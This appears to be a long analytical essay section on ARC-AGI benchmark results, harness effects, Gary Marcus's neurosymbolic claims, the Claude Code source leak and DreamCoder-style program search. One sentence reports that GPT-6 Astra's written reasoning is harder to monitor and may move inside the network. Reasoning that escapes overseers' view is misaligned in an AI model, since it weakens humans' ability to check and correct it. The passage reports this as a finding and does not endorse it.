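The counts don't rule out a tree search. Each attempt of 56,000 tokens could contain branches that o3 explored and dropped, and a second model, rather than a vote, could choose among the answers. OpenAI has not published o3's architecture, the problems it was trained on, or how its attempts were combined. ARC Prize wrote in the June 2025 article that outsiders couldn't tell which AI companies were using which of these techniques.

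The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one tested earlier. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it used less computing power, had not trained directly on ARC puzzles, and had extra training for chat. It scored 41 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 53 per cent at medium. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the drop in score.

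Part of Chollet's reading is correct even if o3 is a single network writing one token after another. A model that tries a rule, finds that it fails on the second example and returns to an earlier idea is searching, in the ordinary sense of the word. But the network learned its procedure for choosing what to try next from the grades its answers received, whereas engineers wrote that procedure for AlphaZero.

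### Games without instructions

A model reasoning about a grid puzzle can only go over the given examples again. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, the player has to gather evidence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and may be able to press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

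Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of ten people completed every level on their first encounter with it. They also rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for contests. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

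The score depends on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level. Squaring the ratio punishes waste heavily: an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

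Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. If an AI matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and third, and then gets stuck, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15 per cent. Finishing a level in fewer actions than the baseline earns a limited bonus that can offset weaker results on other levels, but it can't raise the score for a game above 100 per cent or make up for unfinished levels.

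A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the player solved half the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The harness greatly affects these scores. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The provider's harness uses the AI company's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between turns and to summarise the history when it no longer fits.

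| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, best of four | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's | Public | 38.3% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
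| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | Semi-private | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2's November score without naming the harness. It puts GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches that model's result with the provider's harness, so GPT-6.2 probably used the same harness. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 per cent.

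Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses, and that with the same harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, although Sol earned its score on the easier public games.

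Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

### What went wrong in the spring

With the standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, yet both could usually see what their actions did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports this from a review of 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, in which AI tools found patterns and people checked them.

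In the most common failure, a model noticed a local effect but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth action that one key turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it could reproduce the target picture by turning the bucket and then dipping it.

Models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. Success could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, because the level happened to be solvable that way. The next level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets.

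ARC Prize's researchers described the difference between the two models in terms of compression, or reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a rule, often the wrong one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it recognised the reflection but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

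The harness may have caused some of GPT-5.5's indecision by making it forget its conclusions after each move. When OpenAI examined its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent under the standard rules in July.

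### Which help counts as the model's own

Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored zero with or without it. The foundation concluded that the harness contained people's knowledge of particular games and that the resulting scores were weak evidence of the model's ability to handle new ones. It therefore tested models with little software around them.

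OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general settings that are available to all of a provider's customers and weren't developed for the benchmark, as long as testers report them and their cost. He excluded harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the standard harness and the provider's.

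This distinction matters for the narrow thesis because, if a harness supplies the strategy, whoever wrote the harness deserves part of the credit for the score. When a harness only preserves what the model has already worked out, the strategy still comes from the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent without this kind of harness, compared with Sol's 7.8 per cent, and gained a further 37 percentage points with it.

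### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for every reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks privately before it replies:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

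With the provider's harness, the setting hardly mattered. This is evidence against explaining Astra's success by a long private search before each move, which is how Chollet had explained o3's. Astra may still have reasoned, because a model can also reason in its visible replies. That may be why "none" beat "low" with the standard harness, which keeps visible notes and discards private ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solves problems with fewer written steps than Sol, and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. More of the reasoning may therefore happen inside the network, where nobody can read it as a program.

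At the maximum setting with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. Leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

In Chollet's formula, needing little experience (a low *E*) is a sign of intelligence, and Astra needed less experience of each game than people did. But the action count excludes computing power and any relevant practice Astra had during training. At the high setting, the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

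### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes contained a compact code that it made up as it played. In one game, the player clicks on controls that rotate coloured mechanisms or change their length. Astra wrote this plan:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The plan is to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to length 2, and shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1, in that order. A second note recorded where to click for each operation. For example, `rotate=(49,18)` means the control for rotating is at column 49 and row 18, or at row 49 and column 18, depending on how Astra ordered its coordinates.

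Together, the notes work like a small domain-specific language. One lists the operations and their effects in the game, and the other combines them into a sequence. In the 2020 ARC contest, programmers had to write such operations by hand before any search could begin, whereas Astra chose its own after seeing the game. ARC Prize calls the result a shorthand and not a full programming language, because no interpreter defines what the notes mean and Astra itself has to read them and turn them into clicks.

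Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser than those of other models.

The notes also partly answer Chollet's objection that programs written in words are never tested against reality. If Astra predicts that a click will extend a mechanism, the next picture shows whether it did. However, the game can test only one action at a time.

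### Solvers written in code

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, represent the state of the game, search for a route and plan its moves. In a maze game with guards, it began with `maze_solver.py`. When it discovered fighting, it wrote `combat_solver.py`, and when it met guards that moved, it added `patrol_solver.py`. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened.

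Here the language model writes an exact symbolic model, and an ordinary computer runs it. Once the rules of the maze are in code, a search can try thousands of routes inside the program without taking any actions in the game. AlphaZero's search also depended on an exact simulator, but its developers had supplied the rules of Go, whereas Astra worked out the rules by playing and then built the simulator. This weakens the objection that such methods need an expert to formalise each new subject, at least for subjects as simple as these games.

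Much smaller models can use the same approach, but less successfully. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, an entry from Tufa Labs in which a small open language model plays by writing and running Python.

ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG runs as the combined work of the model and its tools, because the human players had no computer to program. The shorthand is therefore better evidence of what the network can do alone. With the provider's harness, Astra did not need the sandbox to reach 99.9 per cent.

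### Placing the reasoning models

On the first placement question, o3 and Astra clearly belong with deep learning, because they acquire their knowledge by gradient descent. On the second question, about the symbolic part, engineers built no symbolic engine into either model, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows. Astra writes symbolic models when it needs them and, if it has a sandbox, runs them in Python, which has existed since 1991.

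This is good evidence for the broad thesis. Chollet had argued that curve-fitting gives only the kind of abstraction used to judge similarity, and that exact structure requires discrete search. But a network trained by gradient descent wrote Astra's notes, which contain exact structure. Success on ARC-AGI-3 went together with better models of the games, which supports his view that symbolic models are valuable for unfamiliar problems. The evidence counts against his view that engineers must put a search over programs in control.

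The version of the narrow thesis that includes reinforcement learning and a harness also gains support. The standard harness stayed the same from one release to the next, so the improvement came from the language model. The version that relies on pretraining alone has much less support. According to The Decoder, Chollet pointed out that GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors but not a reasoning model, reached only about 10 per cent on ARC.

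The scores are weaker support than they appear because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Astra. Its announcement mentions "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't describe them. If the bets were larger versions of known methods, Astra is strong evidence that scaling works. If one was a new way of learning, the narrow thesis, which assumes training roughly as it is now, loses its best example, and the method might count as a new idea even under the broad thesis. For the same reason, the third placement question, whether a known recipe improves with scale, has no definite answer here.

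Developers may also have prepared their models for this kind of game. The format was public by the time Anthropic trained Opus 5 and OpenAI trained Astra, so either company could have generated many similar games for practice. OpenAI says that its harness settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, but it's still possible that its training did. Since the private games differ from the public ones, such practice would help only by teaching general habits, such as testing each control separately. Those habits are useful, but a model that learned them from thousands of similar games is less impressive than one that worked them out for itself.

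There is some evidence of this for Opus 5. The Decoder describes its results on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. It roughly tied with Claude Fable 5, which it had beaten by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, one of ARC-AGI-3's developers, replied that a single bad game could be an isolated regression, and Ning agreed that the model had made some broader gains.

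Astra's other results are uneven too. In OpenAI's own table, it more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it scored only 61.2 to Sol's 60.9. If general intelligence had improved as much as the ARC-AGI-3 score did, the index should have risen more, unless it mostly measures knowledge and skills that Sol already had.

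ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that it is general AI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so a few observations can establish a rule. A wrong prediction usually shows up within a move or two. In the earlier example of running a school, feedback is slow, and the same decision may affect classes differently.

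## Tools and hand-written code around a model

When Astra wrote Python solvers for a maze, a neural network produced the code and an ordinary interpreter ran it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, counts any such combination as neurosymbolic. He thinks the spread of code tools since 2023 vindicates views he has held for decades, and he credits the tools with much of AI's recent progress. If he is right about the source of that progress, the narrow thesis loses much of its support.

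### Marcus's case

Like Chollet, Marcus holds that neural networks and symbolic systems make up for each other's weaknesses. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that AI needs three things from the symbolic tradition. The first is variables, which let anybody who knows that *y* = 3*x* + 2 work out *y* for an *x* that nobody has tried before. The second is structure, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably differs in meaning from "astronaut rides horse". The third is a way to keep facts about individuals separate from facts about their kind. Marcus warned in 2001 that networks without this separation would overgeneralize, and he considers today's hallucinations an example.

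Marcus's main opponent was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2018 Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and said that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that OpenAI did put a program inside in 2023, when it let its models call a Python interpreter. He calls this "neurosymbolic" under Chollet's broad definition, which covers any such combination of a model and a program.

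Marcus bases his claim that the tools matter on a graph that xAI presented when it launched its model Grok 4. The graph plots scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, against the scale of training. Scores without tools were levelling off well below the maximum, while scores with tools were much higher. Marcus argues from the shape of the two curves rather than from particular scores, and admits that the units on the horizontal axis are unclear. The graph is therefore good evidence that tools helped Grok 4, but weak evidence about how much more scaling could achieve.

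The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why tools help. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. The number of moves is

*T*(*n*) = 2 · *T*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which is 255 for eight discs. A model that writes out each move correctly 99 per cent of the time would get through all 255 only about 8 per cent of the time. A program of a few lines makes no such slips. Marcus cites a paper by Apple researchers in which language models without code failed at eight discs, and a reply in which models did much better when they could write code.

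Marcus acknowledges that a language model still writes the code, and that the code is often wrong when a problem is unlike the training examples. A tool therefore helps only as far as the model can use it correctly.

### The branching code in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets the model Claude read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a debugging file had been included in a routine update by mistake.

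In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus wrote that Claude Code was that advance and that the leak of its code proved it was neurosymbolic. He described a "kernel" at its centre, `print.ts`, with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. A branch point is a place where a program's next step depends on a condition, such as an if-then rule. Marcus thought the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised the design at once.

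Marcus probably took the figures from *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an essay he linked to, according to a reader's comment. The essay gives the same three numbers as evidence of bad engineering. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) also reports the 486, as the code's cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many separate paths run through code. According to a programmer quoted in *The Snake That Ate Itself*, the 3,167 lines run the agent, but they also limit the rate of requests, log in to Amazon's cloud service, load plug-ins and recover from interruptions. An email program needs many such branches too, and they add nothing to its intelligence.

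`print.ts` is also probably not the kernel. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* and *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) both locate the core loop in another file, `query.ts`. On X, Marcus counted 500,000 lines of symbolic code in all, but that total includes the code for a hidden virtual pet.

### One step of a coding agent

A better way to judge the symbolic code is to follow it through one step. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to find out why a test is failing. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes the sequence:

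1. The fixed code assembles a prompt from the request, the conversation so far, the state of the project, the user's saved notes and a list of available tools. If the prompt is too long, it shortens or summarises older material.
2. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. Here it might ask to run the failing test.
3. The fixed code checks whether the model may do this. It splits a shell command into its parts and compares each with the user's rules, and it may ask the user for permission.
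4. The computer runs the command, and the fixed code adds the output to the conversation. If the output is very long, the model gets a preview.
5. The fixed code checks 11 reasons to stop, such as a spent budget or a user's interruption. If none applies and the reply contained a tool call, the loop starts again.

The model decides what to investigate, what the error message means, which lines to change and when the work is done. The fixed code controls what input the model receives and which actions it may take, but it doesn't diagnose the fault, and it passes on good and useless repairs alike. The test is a more important symbolic contribution because it gives the model exact feedback, much as Lean does for a proof. But the test belongs to the user's project, and the model has to choose to run it.

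Some of the fixed code does contain strategy. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, notes that Claude Code comes with ready-made sub-agents for exploring a project, planning changes and running tests. Its developers decided in advance that this was a sensible way to divide up programming. But this is general advice, such as a new employee might get, and the model still has to do the exploring and planning. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares coding agents on features such as the control loop, the tool interface, memory and isolation from the rest of the computer. Nearly all of these concern how a model works with a computer rather than how to program.

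Marcus went further and claimed that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. Testing this would require changing the model while keeping the harness, then changing the harness while keeping the model. His own experience is evidence against the claim. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive. The leaked program was version 2.1.88, while Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models people ran in it, so the improvement he noticed probably came with a new model.

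### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

Marcus has better evidence from robotics. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural system with a hybrid on a simulated robot arm that had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of discs.

The neural system was π0, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. They also trained a second copy to follow individual commands and gave it a perfect plan.

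The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, none of which showed a complete game. People labelled the steps, and a logic solver derived rules for what each action requires and changes. A conventional planning program then searched for a sequence of actions, and small neural networks located the blocks and moved the arm.

| | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
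| Success at a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The hybrid used about an eightieth of the energy in training and a tenth in play. It was also the only system to solve the four-block game, which none of them had been trained on.

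The planner accounts for less of the hybrid's advantage than the table suggests. A three-block game takes seven moves. If π0 succeeds at each move 87 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it should finish 0.87⁷, or 38 per cent, of its games. It actually finished 34 per cent. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93 per cent, against a measured 95. Clumsy handling of the blocks can therefore explain nearly all of π0's failures with three blocks, and Duggan and colleagues also attribute them mainly to inaccurate movements. The second copy was even clumsier, and a perfect plan didn't help it.

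Planning matters more with four blocks, where π0 alone repeated the opening moves it had learned for three blocks. But a language model might have supplied the plan. Given the rules and pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84 per cent of 50 trials, though each took about a minute. Two much smaller models never wrote a valid plan.

The study covers one simulated puzzle, which has exact rules, and one family of neural robot controllers. Marcus accepts that the hybrid is "purpose-built" and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

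Later work suggests that planners still help, but by varying amounts. *SkipVLA* (2026) added classical planning to two newer models on a real robot that picked up and placed objects. Energy use fell by 29 per cent with one model and 52 per cent with the other, far short of the tenfold difference in the Hanoi games. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a tree search over explicit rules let models of 4 to 27 billion weights beat larger neural systems at long tasks. The planner supplied the possible actions at each point, so the small models didn't have to work them out.

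### Is a Python interpreter what Marcus asked for?

Many programmers found the 2025 essay unconvincing. Running code was an obvious use of a language model long before Grok 4. People were discussing it around the time of GPT-3, and OpenAI released its code-writing model Codex in 2021. In the Hacker News discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the essay a surrender and wrote that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022.

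Another objection is that using a symbolic tool doesn't make the user symbolic. An accountant gets more sums right with a calculator, but we don't conclude that the accountant's brain needed one built in. Greenblatt made a similar point about programmers and interpreters. Marcus can answer that he is describing the whole system, and by Chollet's definition he is correct. But that definition also covers an accountant using a calculator, so it is little help in deciding what kind of AI to build.

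Marcus also seemed to be asking for a bigger change in his earlier criticism. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out". A reader could reasonably have expected its successor to be a different kind of machine rather than a chatbot that can run Python.

Marcus responds by citing his older papers. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he saw no need to abandon deep learning, called it "one tool among many" and proposed integrating it with symbolic systems. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he presented hybrids as the first of four steps; the others concerned knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He says only the first has happened. In the 2025 essay, he calls a neurosymbolic foundation necessary but probably not sufficient, and says general AI needs far more integration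 than an interpreter added to a language model.

These papers show that Marcus has not been inconsistent, but they also make his vindication less significant. If attaching an interpreter to a model meets the request he made in 2018, the request was modest and fits easily within the broad thesis. Hinton's remark about "putting programs inside" looks wrong, but neither prosaic thesis depends on it. Marcus's position conflicts with those theses over what he says is still missing.

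Marcus's 2025 list of missing items included a way to build symbolic models of the world on the fly. Astra's notes on its games look like an early version of this, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) Marcus called them "extraordinarily" vindicating. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra supports his view that symbolic models are useful. But a language model wrote those notes, which is some evidence against another suggestion he made in 2025, that leaving language models at the core may be a mistake.

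### Who wrote the symbolic part

Chollet defines "neurosymbolic" broadly, but in March 2026 he argued that the intelligence in a harness built for one task comes from the people who wrote it. Greg Kamradt told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the ARC-AGI-3 tests excluded such help.

By this standard, the Hanoi robot is a mixed case. A logic solver produced its rules, not gradient descent, but the solver already existed and people labelled the steps. Nobody has shown that the same method would scale to ordinary work. Claude Code fits both the broad thesis and the narrow thesis with a harness, because the model supplies the knowledge of programming and the rest is conventional software.

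Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, said in March 2026 that Claude Code is "100% written by Claude Code". *The Snake That Ate Itself* cites an analysis that calls such claims misleading because Anthropic never defined the measure. But if the claim is even roughly true, a language model wrote most of the symbolic code that Marcus credits for the product's success, while people decided what the code should do.

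Whether better models need less of this code depends on its purpose. Code that sets out a strategy for a particular task seems to be becoming less useful. The winners of ARC Prize's first milestone contest for ARC-AGI-3 reported that handmade tools hurt their model's performance, and that their gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images. The third-placed entry could generate several possible moves and choose among them, but this feature was switched off in its best run. These are contestants' reports on small models, so they are suggestive at most.

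Models are also taking over some routine work from the surrounding code. According to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), OpenAI trained the models behind its coding agent, Codex, to summarise a long session and continue from the summary. The surrounding code still triggers the summary when the model's working memory is about 90 per cent full.

Code that connects a model to the world shows no sign of disappearing. OpenAI released an updated Codex harness alongside Astra to make computer use faster, and Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on a harness that preserved its reasoning. Permission checks may even grow as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage.

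## Replacing gradient descent with a search for short programs

Gradient descent still sets a language model's weights, however much code surrounds the model. François Chollet and Mike Knoop want to replace gradient descent. Their laboratory, Ndea, is trying to develop machine learning that produces short programs instead of trained networks. They call their proposed method for finding these programs symbolic descent.

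### What Ndea says it is building

Chollet explained the plan on 27 March 2026 in an interview with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs Ndea. Ndea's method would fit models to data, as deep learning does, but the models would be symbolic and as simple as possible. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the interview, he expects these models to need far less data, run more efficiently and generalize better.

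For example, a network trained on records of the planets' positions might use millions of weights to reproduce the orbits. A symbolic model could be a few lines long and contain Newton's law of gravitation. A coding agent writes programs for its user but keeps its own knowledge in a network's weights, whereas Ndea plans to store the knowledge in the program itself.

Chollet put the odds of his approach succeeding at about 10 to 15 per cent, which Summify describes as the chance of immediate success. He also thought general AI could arrive by about 2030. Together, these estimates suggest he thinks general AI is more likely to come from another approach than from his own.

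His criticism of deep learning seems to have softened as well. In 2024 he called the inability to adapt an intrinsic limitation of curve-fitting. In Summify's account of the 2026 interview, he accepted that scaling was driving progress but said it was not necessarily optimal. The later criticism, like his definition of intelligence, concerns efficiency, so it contradicts neither prosaic thesis. However, Y Combinator titled one chapter of the interview "Why Deep Learning Hits a Wall", so he may still hold the stronger 2024 view.

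Chollet also suggested that general AI might fit in under 10,000 lines of code, not counting the large knowledge base it would work on. The code that trains a basic language model is also much shorter than 10,000 lines, and almost all of the model's knowledge is in its weights. A short codebase therefore wouldn't show that Ndea had abandoned deep learning. Whether it had would depend on how the system fills its knowledge base.

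### Why a shorter model may be a better one

Summify links Ndea's aim to the minimum description length principle, a rule for choosing between models of the same data. The best model *M* of the data *D* is the one that minimises

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* given *M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and *L*(*D* given *M*) is the number it takes to write down the data for somebody who already has the model.

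Suppose the data are pairs of numbers in which the second is always three times the first plus two. One model is a table that stores the second number of every pair, at 10 bits each. Another is the rule *x* × 3 + 2, which has five symbols. If the language has 16 symbols, each takes 4 bits, so the rule takes 20 bits. Both models reproduce the data exactly, so the second term is zero for both.

| Number of pairs | Table | Rule |
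|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 20 bits |
| 2 | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 3 | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 20 bits |

With a single pair the table is shorter, which is the right result because one pair is little evidence for any rule. From the third pair on, the rule is shorter. Unlike the table, the rule also gives an answer for numbers that aren't in the data.

The second term covers exceptions. If five of the 100 pairs contain errors, identifying each wrong pair takes 7 bits and giving its value takes 10, which adds 85 bits in all. The rule's total rises to 105 bits, still about a tenth of the table's. If the numbers were random, nearly every pair would be an exception to any short rule, and the table would be shorter.

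The principle also works for neural networks. CompressARC, the tiny network that trains on one puzzle at a time, reduces a similar sum by gradient descent. Ndea has to find the minimum without a gradient. The program *x* × 3 + 1 is one symbol away from the right rule, but it gets every pair wrong, so it scores no better than nonsense of the same length. Giving credit for near misses would help here, but many programs fail completely when one step is wrong. Ndea hasn't explained how symbolic descent would get around this.

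The length of a rule also depends on the language. In a language without arithmetic, the rule would have to define addition and multiplication, and might take 200 bits. A table of fewer than 20 pairs would then be shorter than the rule. A system that could add useful words to its own language would therefore discover rules from less data.

### How DreamCoder builds its own language

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that does this. Since Ndea hasn't published its method, DreamCoder is the best worked example of learning by searching for short programs. It starts with some basic functions and typically 100 to 200 training tasks from one subject, then repeats three phases:

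1. **Waking.** DreamCoder tries to solve the tasks. For each one, a neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions the solution will use. The system tries programs in order of their estimated probability, and keeps up to five that work.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and adds a shared part to its library of functions if this shortens the total description.
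3. **Dreaming.** It combines library functions at random into new programs, runs them to create made-up problems, and solves those problems with its usual search. Gradient descent then trains the network to predict the solutions, using an equal mix of made-up and real tasks.

The second phase applies the minimum description length principle. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the length of the library plus the total length of the programs written with it.

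Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. Both programs need to loop through the list. If the loop takes 12 symbols and the arithmetic takes 2, the two programs take 28 symbols. The system can instead store the loop in the library once, for 12 symbols, and each program then needs only 3: one to call the loop and two for the arithmetic. This reduces the total to 18. If only one program used the loop, storing it would raise the total from 14 to 15, so the system would not add it to the library.

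DreamCoder discovered this loop, which programmers call `map`, from these two tasks. The shared part was hard to see in the original programs, which had about 10¹⁴ equivalent forms. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that represents all these forms with about a million nodes, so searching them for shared parts takes minutes instead of centuries.

DreamCoder then uses its new functions to build others. In tasks about lists, it first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally used the *n*th largest to sort. Its sorting program calls five functions and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program has 32 function calls when written in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

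DreamCoder trained on 128 text-editing tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.". It then solved 79.6 per cent of the 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition within ten minutes each, up from 3.7 per cent before training. With the competition's more generous computing limits, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best entry's 82.4. The competition supplied a handmade set of operations for each problem, while DreamCoder used one library that it had learned for all of them.

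It also learned 93 per cent of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and general functions for handling lists, and first built vector operations. It then built a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. This resembles what Ndea hopes to do, though people had chosen the laws and prepared clean data for each.

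### What the network does, and where growth stalls

DreamCoder also faces the combinatorial explosion and counters it with its library and network. A better library makes programs shorter but adds more functions to choose from at each step. The network rules out most of those functions.

Suppose the starting language offers ten choices at each step. A 32-step program is then one of 10³² possibilities. Adding 20 library functions raises the choices to 30 per step but shortens the program to five steps, which leaves 30⁵, or about 24 million, possibilities. If the network narrows each step to five likely functions, 5⁵ = 3,125 programs remain.

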